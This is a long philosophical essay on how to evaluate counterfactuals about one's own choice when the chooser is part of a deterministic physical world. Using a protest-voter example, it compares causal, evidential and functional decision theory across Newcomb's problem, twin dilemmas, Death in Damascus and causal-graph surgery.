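# Counterfactuals About One's Own Decision When the Decider Is Part of the Physical World

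## The question and what it takes to ask it

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. People make such claims about their own decisions when they plan, feel regret or accept blame, and one of the two main theories of rational choice uses counterfactuals in its formula. These claims are hard to spell out because the person deciding is a physical thing, made of the same matter as her surroundings and subject to the same laws. If she had decided differently, her brain would have been in a different state, and a full account of the counterfactual has to include how it came to be in that state.

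Suppose two candidates, Archer and Boyd, are running in an election. One voter prefers Archer, but his campaign has annoyed her, and the last forecast has him losing by 613 votes. Since he seems to have no chance anyway, she casts a protest vote for Boyd. Another 3,000 voters with the same forecast and a similar grievance reason much as she does and do the same. The forecast already counts all of these protest votes. That night she wonders what would have happened if she had voted for Archer.

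The quick answer is that her vote made no difference, because moving one ballot from Boyd's pile to Archer's cuts the margin by two, to 611, and Boyd still wins. Berker, in *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, thinks this reasoning is confused from the start, because a vote can help determine the winner even when changing it would have changed nothing. He may well be right about what determines a winner, but the voter wants to know what would have happened if she had voted differently. The arithmetic is a poor guide to that for a different reason, which is that it changes her ballot but leaves out whatever caused the change. She marked her ballot because of something that went on in her head, and some of the causes of that were also at work in the heads of 3,000 other people.

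### Which facts come along

Counterfactuals differ from ordinary "if" sentences about what is actually so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a well-known pair of examples. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, since somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows. We evaluate the first sentence, an indicative, by adding its supposition to what we already believe about the actual world and working out what follows. For the second, a subjunctive, we have to imagine another world and work out what happens in it.

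Building a counterfactual situation means deciding which facts to keep from the actual world. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1947 that this is difficult. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match in an ordinary room, but only if we keep the oxygen, the dryness and the still air. We can't keep every actual fact, because one of them is that the match never lit. Goodman suggested keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with striking it. These are presumably the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but that is another counterfactual, so the definition is circular.

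People can contradict each other about what would happen if someone acted differently because they hold different facts fixed. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines two people on a high roof with no safety net below. One says that if the other were to jump, she would die. The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump, there would be a net and she would live. Neither claim seems false, but they can't both be true. The first speaker holds fixed the absence of a net and gives up the other's good sense, while the second holds fixed her own good sense and supposes that there is a net.

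The voter can have the same argument with herself. She might think, "If I had voted for Archer, Boyd would still have won," which holds everybody else's vote fixed. Or she might think, "I was never going to vote for Archer after that campaign, so if I had, it must have been a better campaign, and plenty of others would have come back to him too," which holds her temperament fixed and changes the campaign. The second thought sounds like a dodge, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it without a rule for what to hold fixed.

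### Why something besides the vote must differ

Determinism makes the problem sharp. It is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. Let $H$ be a complete description of the world on some morning in 1900, $L$ the laws, and $v$ the fact that she votes for Boyd. If determinism is true, then

$$(H \land L) \Rightarrow v, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \neg v \Rightarrow (\neg H \lor \neg L).$$

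In any world where she doesn't vote for Boyd, either 1900 was different or the actual laws fail somewhere. The philosopher Dorr defines determinism as the thesis that the true laws, plus at least one true history-proposition (roughly, a full account of how things have gone), entail every proposition with which they are consistent. So if her vote for Boyd is consistent with the laws and that history, they entail it.

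Most people think that choosing differently would have broken no law of nature and would have left the initial conditions of the universe unchanged. The commentary *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes these two intuitions, which appear incompatible under determinism, and notes that giving up either one is widely thought to cause problems for causal decision theory. Gallow believes he can keep both, but the commentary's writer isn't convinced.

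Determinism makes it hard to keep the damage small, partly because only a state of the whole world fixes what happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Mary, who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star, Sirius, catches her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix that she would, because the light from Sirius had not yet entered the solar system. So even a very careful description of the voter's town is not enough to fix the voter's decision.

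The other feature is that in most deterministic physical theories, the present state of the world fixes the past as well as the future. If one neuron were different at the moment she picks up the pencil, and the laws were the same, every earlier moment would also have to be at least slightly different. We tend to forget this because we think of causes as coming before their effects, but the encyclopedia's entry finds no support in physics for treating the past as fixed in a way that the present is not.

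Nobody knows whether the actual world is deterministic. The basic equation of quantum mechanics is deterministic, and whether the theory involves chance depends on how one interprets it. Indeterminism would partly ease the voter's problem, since a chance event in her brain might have tipped her towards Archer with the same past and the same laws. But if her reasons had made the protest vote almost certain, voting for Archer with that past and those laws would have taken a freak neural event, and she was not asking what would have happened if she had had one.

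Determinism is also different from predictability. A world could follow strict laws without any creature in it being able to work out what comes next. So the voter may well deliberate without knowing how she will vote, even if the state of the world in 1900 had already determined it.

### Three ways to hold the outside fixed

Much of decision theory assumes that the chooser is separate from what she is choosing about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this assumption with Alexei, who plays a video game. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Their other character, Emmy, is like the voter in that she lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Which action she takes is itself a fact about that environment, and since she will take only one, it is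 unclear what it means to compare it with the others.

It helps to divide her world into an inside and an outside. The inside is the physical system that produces the decision, for most purposes her brain. The outside is everything else. The boundary is partly a matter of choice. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, one of them may think of herself as controlling both robots or only her own body, depending on what she counts as "herself".

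Two terms from statistical mechanics are also useful. A microstate is the exact physical state of a system, down to every particle. A macrostate is a coarse description that many microstates share, such as the temperature and pressure of the air in the polling station. Shuffling the air molecules changes the microstate but not the temperature.

"Change the inside and hold the outside fixed" now sounds like a clear instruction, but it can mean at least three things.

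It can mean keeping everything outside her exactly as it was at the moment of the decision, down to the microstate. The overview *Causal decision theories* describes imagining the universe as it exists when you act, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forwards. The other 3,000 brains are then unchanged, so those people vote as they did unless her changed act somehow affects them, and the margin is 611. Much depends on the moment, though, because most of the ballots are still blank at eight in the morning and are in the boxes by nine at night. And because deterministic laws also run backwards, the altered state implies a past that differs from the actual one.

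It can mean keeping only the outside's macrostate. The forecast, the rain, Archer's leaflets and the ballots already in the boxes all stay the same, but the exact positions of molecules may differ. The changed decision can then have an ordinary physical cause without any visible difference beforehand. But if the fine detail may vary outside her head, it may also vary in the heads of the other 3,000, and keeping the visible facts fixed does not determine whether their unmade decisions change with hers or stay the same.

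Holding the facts fixed can also mean keeping only those she has observed. She has read the forecast and got wet on the way to the polling station, so the forecast and the rain stay fixed. She has not seen how anyone else voted, so their votes can differ, even the ones already in the box. What is fixed then depends on what she knows, and two people in neighbouring booths who had read different newspapers would hold different things fixed. That is natural for a claim about what to expect but odd for a claim about what would have happened.

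### Two formulas

So far the voter has asked her question after the fact. If she asks it beforehand, in order to decide, the answer steers the vote. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the act with the best expected effects, counting only what the act causes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells her to choose the act that gives the best expectation when she conditions on performing it. Write $a$ for an act, $s_i$ for the possible states of the world, and $U(a, s_i)$ for how good it is to do $a$ in state $s_i$. Then

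$$EU_{\text{EDT}}(a) = \sum_i P(s_i \mid a)\, U(a, s_i)$$

$$EU_{\text{CDT}}(a) = \sum_i P(a > s_i)\, U(a, s_i)$$

$P(s_i \mid a)$ is the ordinary conditional probability $P(s_i \land a)/P(a)$, which is defined only if she gives the act some chance of happening. $a > s_i$ is the counterfactual "if I were to do $a$, $s_i$ would obtain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed the formula with $a > s_i$ in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. Lewis preferred to avoid these conditionals because "if I tossed this coin it would land heads" may be neither true nor false. He instead averaged over hypotheses $K_i$ about what does and doesn't depend causally on the act, giving the act the value $\sum_i P(K_i)\, U(K_i \land a)$. His version and the counterfactual one agree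 on all the cases below.

The formulas differ only in the probability they use, and in simple cases this difference doesn't matter. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a small example where it can. Someone can take either a \$1 bill or a \$100 bill. Given that she takes the \$1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys \$1 bills for \$1,000. But if she were to take the \$1 instead of the \$100, she would just be poorer. On their account, the theories differ in how they construct the hypothetical situation used to evaluate an act, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

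### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the formulas give different answers is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. She is right 99% of the time, and she can no longer change what is in the boxes.

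| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

If the predictor is equally accurate with both kinds of chooser and only money matters, then under EDT taking one box is worth $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$ dollars, and taking both is worth $0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$. The same calculation favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

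Under CDT the act has no influence on what is in the box, so the probability that the million is there is the same number $q$ whichever act one supposes. Taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$, and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$. Taking both is therefore worth \$1,000 more for every value of $q$, regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the two-boxers' best reply. In its thought experiment, a friend who has seen inside the opaque box will signal which choice is better for you. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. You already know what she will advise, so the argument goes, and you should therefore take both boxes. The chapter compares the rich one-boxers to blond people who collect a million by pressing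 a button marked "blonde", which would give dark-haired people nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply by making the predictor perfect. A causal decision theorist who has just left with \$1,000 will say that he would have got nothing if he had taken one box. He is describing a world in which a perfect predictor gets his choice wrong, which is a strange basis for a decision. This doesn't refute him, though. Howard Sobel, for one, argued that guaranteed accuracy leaves the character of the problem unchanged, since the contents of the box still do not depend causally on the act.

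The two sides disagree because they hold different things fixed, not because either has miscalculated. A stack of banknotes is a macroscopic part of the outside at the moment of choice, so it stays the same whether one holds fixed the exact state of the outside or only its macrostate. But the agent hasn't looked in the box, so if one holds only observed facts fixed, the money can vary with the choice.

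Letting unobserved facts vary also causes a problem. Suppose that smoking is harmless but that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. In the chapter's toy version, smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 given that one smokes and 0.2 given that one doesn't. EDT values smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so under EDT one should abstain, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. Defenders of EDT answer that a smoker can feel her craving, and once she has taken that evidence into account, smoking tells her nothing more about her genes. This "tickle defence" works where people can observe the relevant cause in themselves. It is unclear whether the voter can do that with her grievance against Archer.

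### Playing against a copy

Newcomb's predictor is science fiction, but a similar problem can arise between people who think alike. Yudkowsky and Soares put an agent in a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each gets \$1,000,000. If both defect, each gets \$1,000. If only one defects, she gets \$1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs match the table above, with cooperating in place of taking one box and the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. Under CDT, the agent defects because her choice does not affect her twin's and defecting pays \$1,000 more whatever the twin does, while under EDT she cooperates.

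If the twin is an exact physical copy in the same surroundings, and the laws of physics are deterministic, she and the copy must do the same thing. Imagining that she cooperates while the copy's brain stays as it was and the copy defects means imagining that their brains differed. The other player is then no longer an exact copy, which was what made the case interesting. The alternative is to keep them identical and imagine the copy's brain, in another room, changing along with hers with no signal between them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this second option and build functional decision theory (FDT) on it.

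The effect doesn't require exact copies, so it can also arise among real voters, who are merely similar. The chapter gives a version with two similar prisoners, each 80% confident that the other will do as she does. A prisoner who confesses gets five years if her partner also confesses and goes free if the partner stays silent. One who stays silent gets eight years if the partner confesses and one year if not. Under EDT, she should stay silent, because her expected sentence is 2.4 years if she does and 4 years if she confesses. Under CDT, she should still confess. Some people apply this reasoning to elections. *The strange philosophy that convinced me to vote* explains why a Swede who had never voted in a parliamentary election decided to start. He took his choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in a very large universe will do.

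### The order of the steps

To say what would have happened if she had voted for Archer, the voter has to take the following steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Choose what to change: the mark on the ballot, the brain that led to it, or the result of the reasoning wherever anyone carries that reasoning out.
2. Choose what gives way if the world is deterministic, the past or the laws.
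3. See whether the visible state of the world can stay as it was while the fine detail of her brain varies.
4. Test the choice by asking which bets on the past and on the laws it would have her accept.
5. Work out how the 3,000 similar voters would have voted, and what that does to the 613.
6. Decide which observed facts to keep when some of them, such as a forecast that already allows for people like her, depend on what kind of voter she is.
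7. Check that no "if I did that, this would follow" rests on her having already concluded that she won't do it.

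## Choose what to change: the ballot, the brain or the result of the reasoning

Martín Soto points out in *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* that "if the other candidate had won" could describe at least three different changes to the world. Suppose we wonder what would have happened if a Mr. Smith had won the last election. We could change the final count and leave every ballot as it was, but then somebody may check the ballots and find a mistake, so we would be imagining a counting error. We could change the ballots as well, but then many people would remember voting for someone else and be baffled by the result. Or we could change the voters' brains so that they meant to vote for Smith. That requires many more decisions about what else was different in their brains, and Soto suspects that every way of making those decisions brings in changes we didn't want.

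The voter who cast a protest vote for Boyd has the same choice on a smaller scale. If the mark on her paper is all that changes, she still goes home believing she voted for Boyd, and that night she still wonders what would have happened if she had voted for Archer.

Soto finds that one kind of counterfactual has a precise meaning, in which you replace one chunk of atoms with another and keep running the laws of physics from there. But people rarely have this in mind. Someone who asks how yesterday's picnic would have gone in the rain is changing a variable in her head called "yesterday's weather" and working out the rest. If she instead put a rain cloud into the actual sky, the picnickers would see it appear from nowhere and spend the picnic talking about it. Everyday variables don't correspond neatly to chunks of atoms, and Soto thinks matching them up is the hard part of the problem. Most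 decision theorists leave that part aside. They write down a handful of variables, say which ones cause which, and choose one to change.

### How surgery works

The usual way to do this comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. We draw a graph in which each variable has arrows coming in from its direct causes, called its parents, and give each variable a rule for how it depends on them. Anna Salamon uses the example of a beach in *Decision theory*. The season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people go to the beach. To find out whether more people would have gone last Wednesday if it had been sunny, we do the following.

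1. Take the graph with its usual probabilities, and leave the day at Wednesday.
2. Set the weather to "sunny" by hand. Ignore the season, which would normally have influenced it, and leave the rules for all the other variables alone.
3. Work out how many people go to the beach.

The second step, the surgery, cuts the arrow from the season to the weather, so the sunshine we put in is no evidence about the season. If we had merely learned that Wednesday was sunny, we would have become more confident that it was summer.

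Pearl writes $do(X = x)$ for setting $X$ to $x$ in this way. If the variables are $V_1, \dots, V_n$ and $pa_i$ stands for the values of the parents of $V_i$, then

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n \mid do(X = x)) = \prod_{V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

for every combination of values in which $X$ is $x$, and zero for the rest. This is the ordinary probability of the combination with one factor missing, namely the probability that the parents of $X$ would have produced $x$.

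One can also write the graph as a list of equations, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) does for the smoking problem. Let $G$ be the gene, $A$ smoking, $Y$ cancer and $U$ how well things go for the smoker. Each $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that affects its variable.

$$G := f_G(\varepsilon_G), \quad A := f_A(G, \varepsilon_A), \quad Y := f_Y(G, A, \varepsilon_Y), \quad U := f_U(A, Y, \varepsilon_U)$$

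The sign $:=$ means that causation runs from right to left, so we can't rearrange these equations like ordinary ones. Surgery on smoking deletes the second equation and writes the chosen value of $A$ into the others. The gene doesn't change, because $A$ doesn't appear in its equation. If $A$ would have had the chosen value anyway, nothing else changes either.

In the version where smoking is harmless, $A$ also drops out of the equation for cancer. Suppose half of all people smoke. With the earlier probabilities of cancer, 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for everyone else, the overall probability is 0.5. Setting $A$ by surgery, to either smoking or abstaining, leaves it at 0.5. Smoking is then worth $1 - 10 \times 0.5 = -4$ and abstaining $-5$, so smoking is better, whereas under EDT abstaining was better.

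All this is exact once somebody has drawn the graph and chosen the variable. Salamon admits that she glosses over how to get from an English sentence to the list of variables to operate on.

### Three places to cut

For a person's own decision, Salamon finds three plausible variables to change: the act; the agent's "innards", her term for the physical circuitry between the senses and the limbs; and the output of the abstract computation that the agent carries out. In her graph, arrows run from that output to the agent's act, the beliefs of anyone who accurately predicts the agent, and the acts of similar agents in similar circumstances.

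In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers changing only her act. The prediction stays the same, so she takes both boxes. If she instead considers having the brain of a one-boxer, the prediction changes too, because the predictor scanned her brain, and she takes one box. She also takes one box if she considers changing the output of her computation, because the predictor worked out what that computation would return.

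The second and third versions give different answers when she plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy in another room. Her brain and the copy's are alike because they have a common cause, such as whatever process made the copy. Surgery on her brain cuts the arrow from that cause to her brain but not the arrow to the copy's. She imagines having a cooperative brain while the copy's stays the same, so she defects. Salamon's rule is that an agent of this kind cooperates if and only if having cooperative innards would physically cause the other player to cooperate. Surgery on the computation's output changes both players' choices together, so she cooperates.

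The advice we get from changing the brain also depends on when we change it. If the predictor scanned her on Monday and we change her brain on Tuesday, the prediction stays the same and she should take both boxes. To conclude that she should take only one, we have to change her brain before the scan. Similarly, if somebody copied her at noon and we change her brain at eleven, the copy inherits the change and she does better by cooperating.

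Most of the 3,000 other protest voters have never met the woman who voted for Boyd. Their brains resemble hers in the relevant way because they read the same forecast and the same irritating leaflets. Surgery on her brain therefore does not change their votes, and Boyd's margin is 611, the same as with surgery on her ballot. The exceptions are people she influenced, such as a neighbour who heard her complain about Archer. Only surgery on the result of the reasoning could change the strangers' votes, and only if they count as carrying out the same reasoning.

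### The same cuts in one graph

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) puts all of these options into the same notation. It gives each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which sets how the first responds to its causes. Let $D$ be the decision, $U$ the payoff, and $\tilde{D}$ the mechanism of $D$, which is the rule by which the agent decides. In Newcomb's problem, $\tilde{D}$ affects the decision and, through the predictor's own mechanism, the prediction. The decision and the prediction together determine the payoff.

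In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the copy dilemma, two programs have identical source code, and "changing the rule" can mean two things. It can mean changing the physical result of compiling the code on one machine. The source code is then a common cause of two separate rules, and changing one does not change the other. It can also mean changing how the code compiles wherever anyone compiles it, which also changes the other program's rule. They call a graph that represents the first kind of change causal and one that represents the second logical-causal.

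| What one does | Expected value | Newcomb's problem | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act (EDT) | $E[U \mid D = d]$ | one box | cooperate |
| Surgery on the act (CDT) | $E[U \mid do(D = d)]$ | both boxes | defect |
| Surgery on the rule, causal graph | $E[U \mid do(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})]$ | one box | defect |
| Surgery on the rule, logical-causal graph (FDT) | $E[U \mid do(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})]$ | one box | cooperate |

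The third row has the same pattern as Salamon's innards. MacDermott and colleagues call it updateless CDT, because the agent evaluates whole rules without first updating on what it has observed. The last two rows have the same formula and differ only in whether the graph has an arrow from one player's rule to the other's. So the dispute over the copy is about whether that arrow belongs there.

Where one intervenes matters much less for someone who conditions on her decision instead, because evidence about what she decides here and now is also evidence about what people like her decide in situations like this.

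### When something has read the deliberation

Surgery on the act has a defect when something else in the world depends on an earlier stage of the decision. Suppose a scanner in the polling booth reads a voter's brain a second before she marks her ballot and lights a lamp outside, blue for Boyd and amber for Archer. The scanner has never been wrong. If she votes for Boyd, surgery on her ballot changes the vote to Archer but leaves the lamp blue, because the lamp depends on her brain and the surgery changes only the paper.

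Suppose the clerk has orders to void any ballot that doesn't match the lamp. Surgery on the ballot then implies that if she had voted for Archer, the clerk would have voided her vote and Boyd would have won by 612. But people who vote for Archer get an amber lamp and a valid ballot, so this answer describes something that has never happened to anybody and that she has no reason to expect.

The problem gets worse if the clerk wants Boyd to win and announces that he will set fire to the ballot boxes if he ever sees a mismatch. He will never have to do it, because he will never see one. Yet a voter who believes him and evaluates her options by surgery on the ballot must conclude that voting for Archer would start a fire. Anyone who can read an early stage of her decision can manipulate her by promising to do something absurd in a situation that never arises.

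We can avoid this mismatch by stipulating that nobody looks inside the voter. This assumption is implicit in many thought experiments, and it is close enough to the truth in ordinary elections. We can also make the change earlier, before the scan, so that the lamp turns amber along with the vote. That works for a device that reads her brain, but not if the lamp belongs to an oracle in another town who has never scanned her and calculates what she will do from what he knows of people like her. Changing her brain doesn't change his calculation, so to remove the mismatch we have to either change that too, which is the third kind of surgery, or give up surgery and look for a world that is consistent throughout, which Chris Leong calls a raw counterfactual.

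Experiments don't remove the problem either. MacDermott and colleagues describe how, in principle, to measure what someone needs to know to apply CDT. An experimenter would find enough people in the same situation, assign them acts at random, and record how they do. They add that the experimenter must stand outside the system, so that no predictor could have foreseen the assignments. In the polling booth, the experimenter would have to move each voter's hand. Handing her a slip of paper with a name on it would not be enough, because reading it would change her brain, and the lamp would change as a result.

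### Impossible interventions

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, who imagines a reliable predictor failing just this once. They call such interventions impossible.

The best evidence that this matters is a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) work through in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He has already written down whether he will look in Damascus or Aleppo, and he predicts you perfectly. If you are in the other city, you survive, which is worth \$1,000 to you. Going to Aleppo is free. A stranger offers you, for \$1, a truly random coin that will decide where you go. Death can predict whether you will buy it, but not how it will land.

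Let $p$ be your probability that Death will be in Damascus. Surgery on your act leaves $p$ alone, so under CDT

$$U(\text{stay}) = 1000(1 - p), \qquad U(\text{go}) = 1000p, \qquad U(\text{coin}) = 500 - 1 = 499.$$

Whatever $p$ is, either staying or going is worth at least 500, so you turn down the coin, even though buying it would really have given you an even chance of escaping Death. You pick a city instead and die, as you knew you would. You were certain that Death would be wherever you chose to be, but you still valued your choice as if you had at least an even chance of escaping him.

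The two-boxers' excuse that one-boxers get rich because irrationality is rewarded is much weaker here, because Death comes for everybody, the stranger will sell the coin to anybody, and the people who buy it live half the time. This is a good reason to think that surgery on the act alone leaves out something that matters to the decision. It doesn't show that FDT is right, because EDT also recommends buying the coin.

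### Changing what the reasoning concludes

FDT develops Salamon's third option. Levinstein and Soares summarize it as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The agent thinks of her decision as the output of a fixed function, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She asks what would happen if this function returned a different act, and lets everything that depends on its output change too.

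Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the term "subjunctive dependence" to describe what depends on the result of the reasoning. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6288 and 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure the other will too, although neither affects the other and they may differ in design. Both displays depend subjunctively on the sum. If a scribe in Paris copies down what the first calculator displays, her notes also depend on the sum, through ordinary causation, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if that calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other. Had the scribe bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

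Newcomb's predictor is like the second calculator, because she has worked out what the agent's function returns. The gene in the smoking problem is like the pink casing, because it computes nothing and would be there whatever the smoker decided. So FDT recommends taking only one box and also smoking, a combination that neither CDT nor the simple form of EDT recommends. Many people find this pair of answers the most attractive, and that is the main point in FDT's favour.

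Yudkowsky and Soares considered a less exotic version, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, rather than if her own returned something else, and found that it doesn't help. The predictor has predicted the function she actually uses. If she imagines swapping it for another, the prediction stays the same unless she also imagines that everyone who predicted the old function predicted as if it behaved like the new one. But then she is again supposing that the old function returned something else.

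Swapping whole decision methods is more useful for comparing decision theories. Sjölander adds a variable to his model for which decision theory an agent follows, and intervenes on that variable. He imagines that education or policy makes a whole population follow one theory, and compares how well people do under each. This intervention changes many brains at once, but it doesn't require anyone to imagine that a calculation came out differently.

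### Which systems carry out the same reasoning?

FDT needs a way to tell which things in the world depend on a given piece of reasoning. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that often there is no fact about this. His example compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the foreigners use the minus sign as we do, their calculator works out the sum and then flips the sign of the answer, which is a different algorithm. If they use it to mean "positive", the two calculators run the same algorithm with different notation. The machines are physically the same in both cases, so whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people read the display.

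I think the minus sign is the easier part of this problem. FDT doesn't require the two outputs to be the same, as long as one varies with the other in a known way, and the two displays do that under either reading. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* takes roughly this approach.

In that 2024 paper, a decision problem includes a "dependence function" $F_j$ for each predictor or similar agent. If $\pi_0$ is the agent's policy, meaning her probabilities of choosing each act, then the other party's policy is $\pi_j = F_j(\pi_0)$. For an exact copy, $F_j$ returns its input unchanged. A player who always does the opposite, or who follows her only loosely, has a different $F_j$. The problem is well defined only because someone has specified these functions in advance.

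The harder problem is that physical states can be matched with steps in a calculation in too many ways. MacAskill imagines that some process in the American economy happens to match the agent's algorithm under one of these matchings. Nobody wants to say that the economy would have been different if her algorithm had returned something else. But ruling this out requires an account of computation, and he thinks that under almost all existing accounts, very many physical processes count as running very many algorithms at once.

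He also doubts that predictors usually run anything like your algorithm. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might know only where you are from. Levinstein and Soares accept that their theory recommends taking both boxes in a similar case, where the predictor uses only eye colour. Yet they also say that Death's appointment book depends on your algorithm even if he looks up your name and knows nothing about how you think. Presumably the difference is that if you had been going to decide otherwise, the book would have had a different entry but your eyes would have been the same colour. That is plausible, but it is a counterfactual about your decision, and the theory was supposed to tell us which such counterfactuals are true. Goodman ran into the same circularity with his match example.

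A long series of cases lies between predicting from eye colour and running a full simulation. MacAskill objects that a tiny physical change somewhere along it would switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one. EDT's advice also switches, when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, so a switch alone is not a problem. This one is odd because the accuracy could stay the same throughout. FDT's defenders could let dependence come in degrees, but they would have to say how to measure it, and Levinstein and Soares concede that there is no full theory of similarity between algorithms.

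A commenter on Salamon's post would drop the abstract algorithm and compare the physical processes in two heads directly. In the same way, we can compare two similar plants without treating them as instances of one ideal plant. This is a better way to think about the 3,000 voters, whose reasoning is similar to hers in some respects and not in others. But comparing two brains only shows that they are alike, not that we should change the second when we change the first.

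### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

Even if we knew exactly who carries out the same reasoning, we would still have to suppose that the reasoning had a different result, which is a contradiction. If a function returns "Boyd" on certain inputs, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 plus 1048 is 7336, so it could not have returned "Archer" on those same inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and call the lack of a good account of such suppositions the main drawback of their theory.

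Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which grew out of his referee report on their paper, explains why it is hard to supply one. Mathematicians suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to derive an absurdity. If we suppose in the same way that FDT recommends two boxes, we can derive anything, including that the second box contains a round square. The agent's probabilities also no longer obey the usual laws, because she presumably stays certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic entails is false.

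Schwarz also asks whether, if the function had returned something else in this problem, it would also have returned something else in other problems or in the past. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having them would make him miserable, but he values existing, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist. So under FDT he should have children and be miserable, because of a decision his father made before he was born.

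Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people reason well about mathematical claims that may turn out to be contradictions. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, for example, though nobody knows whether it is. This is a fair answer for someone still deliberating, since she doesn't yet know what her reasoning will return. It helps the voter less on election night, when she knows that her reasoning returned "Boyd" and is asking what would have followed from a different result.

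Their more technical reply uses surgery again. If the function's output is a variable in a graph, we can set it by hand and follow the arrows, without deriving anything from a false equation. But somebody now has to draw the arrows. We can use experiments to find ordinary causes, but MacDermott and colleagues write that for logical ones we can't yet say how an agent could find out what she needs to know, even in principle. They suggest conditioning on the decision rule instead of intervening on it, which requires only ordinary observations and probably gives the same advice except in disputed cases such as the smoking problem.

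Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be mathematical. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in this situation, which is false but possible. This is also more natural for the voter, who can easily imagine being a bit less resentful. But it is close to Salamon's option of changing the innards, and it has the same problem with copies, because supposing something about her own character doesn't yet imply anything about the characters of 3,000 strangers.

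FDT's defenders often answer that CDT also needs impossible suppositions, since under determinism a vote for Archer contradicts the actual past and laws combined. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, rejects the comparison because a causal decision theorist doesn't have to hold the initial conditions fixed. She holds fixed the facts about what depends causally on her act, so she never has to imagine doing one act after initial conditions that guarantee the other. But the state of the world in 1900 doesn't depend causally on anybody's vote today. If she lets that state differ anyway, she has to explain how it differs, and if she doesn't, the laws must be violated somewhere, even if only by a small miracle inside her head.

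## Choose what gives way if the world is deterministic: the past or the laws

Whether the voter changes her ballot, her brain or the result of her reasoning, she must also choose between changing the past and changing the laws if the world is deterministic. The state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together guaranteed that she would vote for Boyd. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) turns this into a set of claims that are each hard to give up but can't all be true. As before, $H$ describes the world in 1900, $L$ is the laws and $v$ is her vote for Boyd. Let $A$ be a vote for Archer.

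1. The past: $A > H$. If she had voted for Archer, 1900 would have been exactly as it was.
2. The laws: $A > L$. If she had voted for Archer, the actual laws would still have held.
3. Closure: if $A > X$ and $A > Y$, and $X$ and $Y$ together entail $Z$, then $A > Z$.
4. The act: it is false that $A > v$. If she had voted for Archer, she would not have voted for Boyd.

Since $H$ and $L$ entail $v$, the claims about the past, the laws and closure imply that if she had voted for Archer, she would have voted for Boyd.

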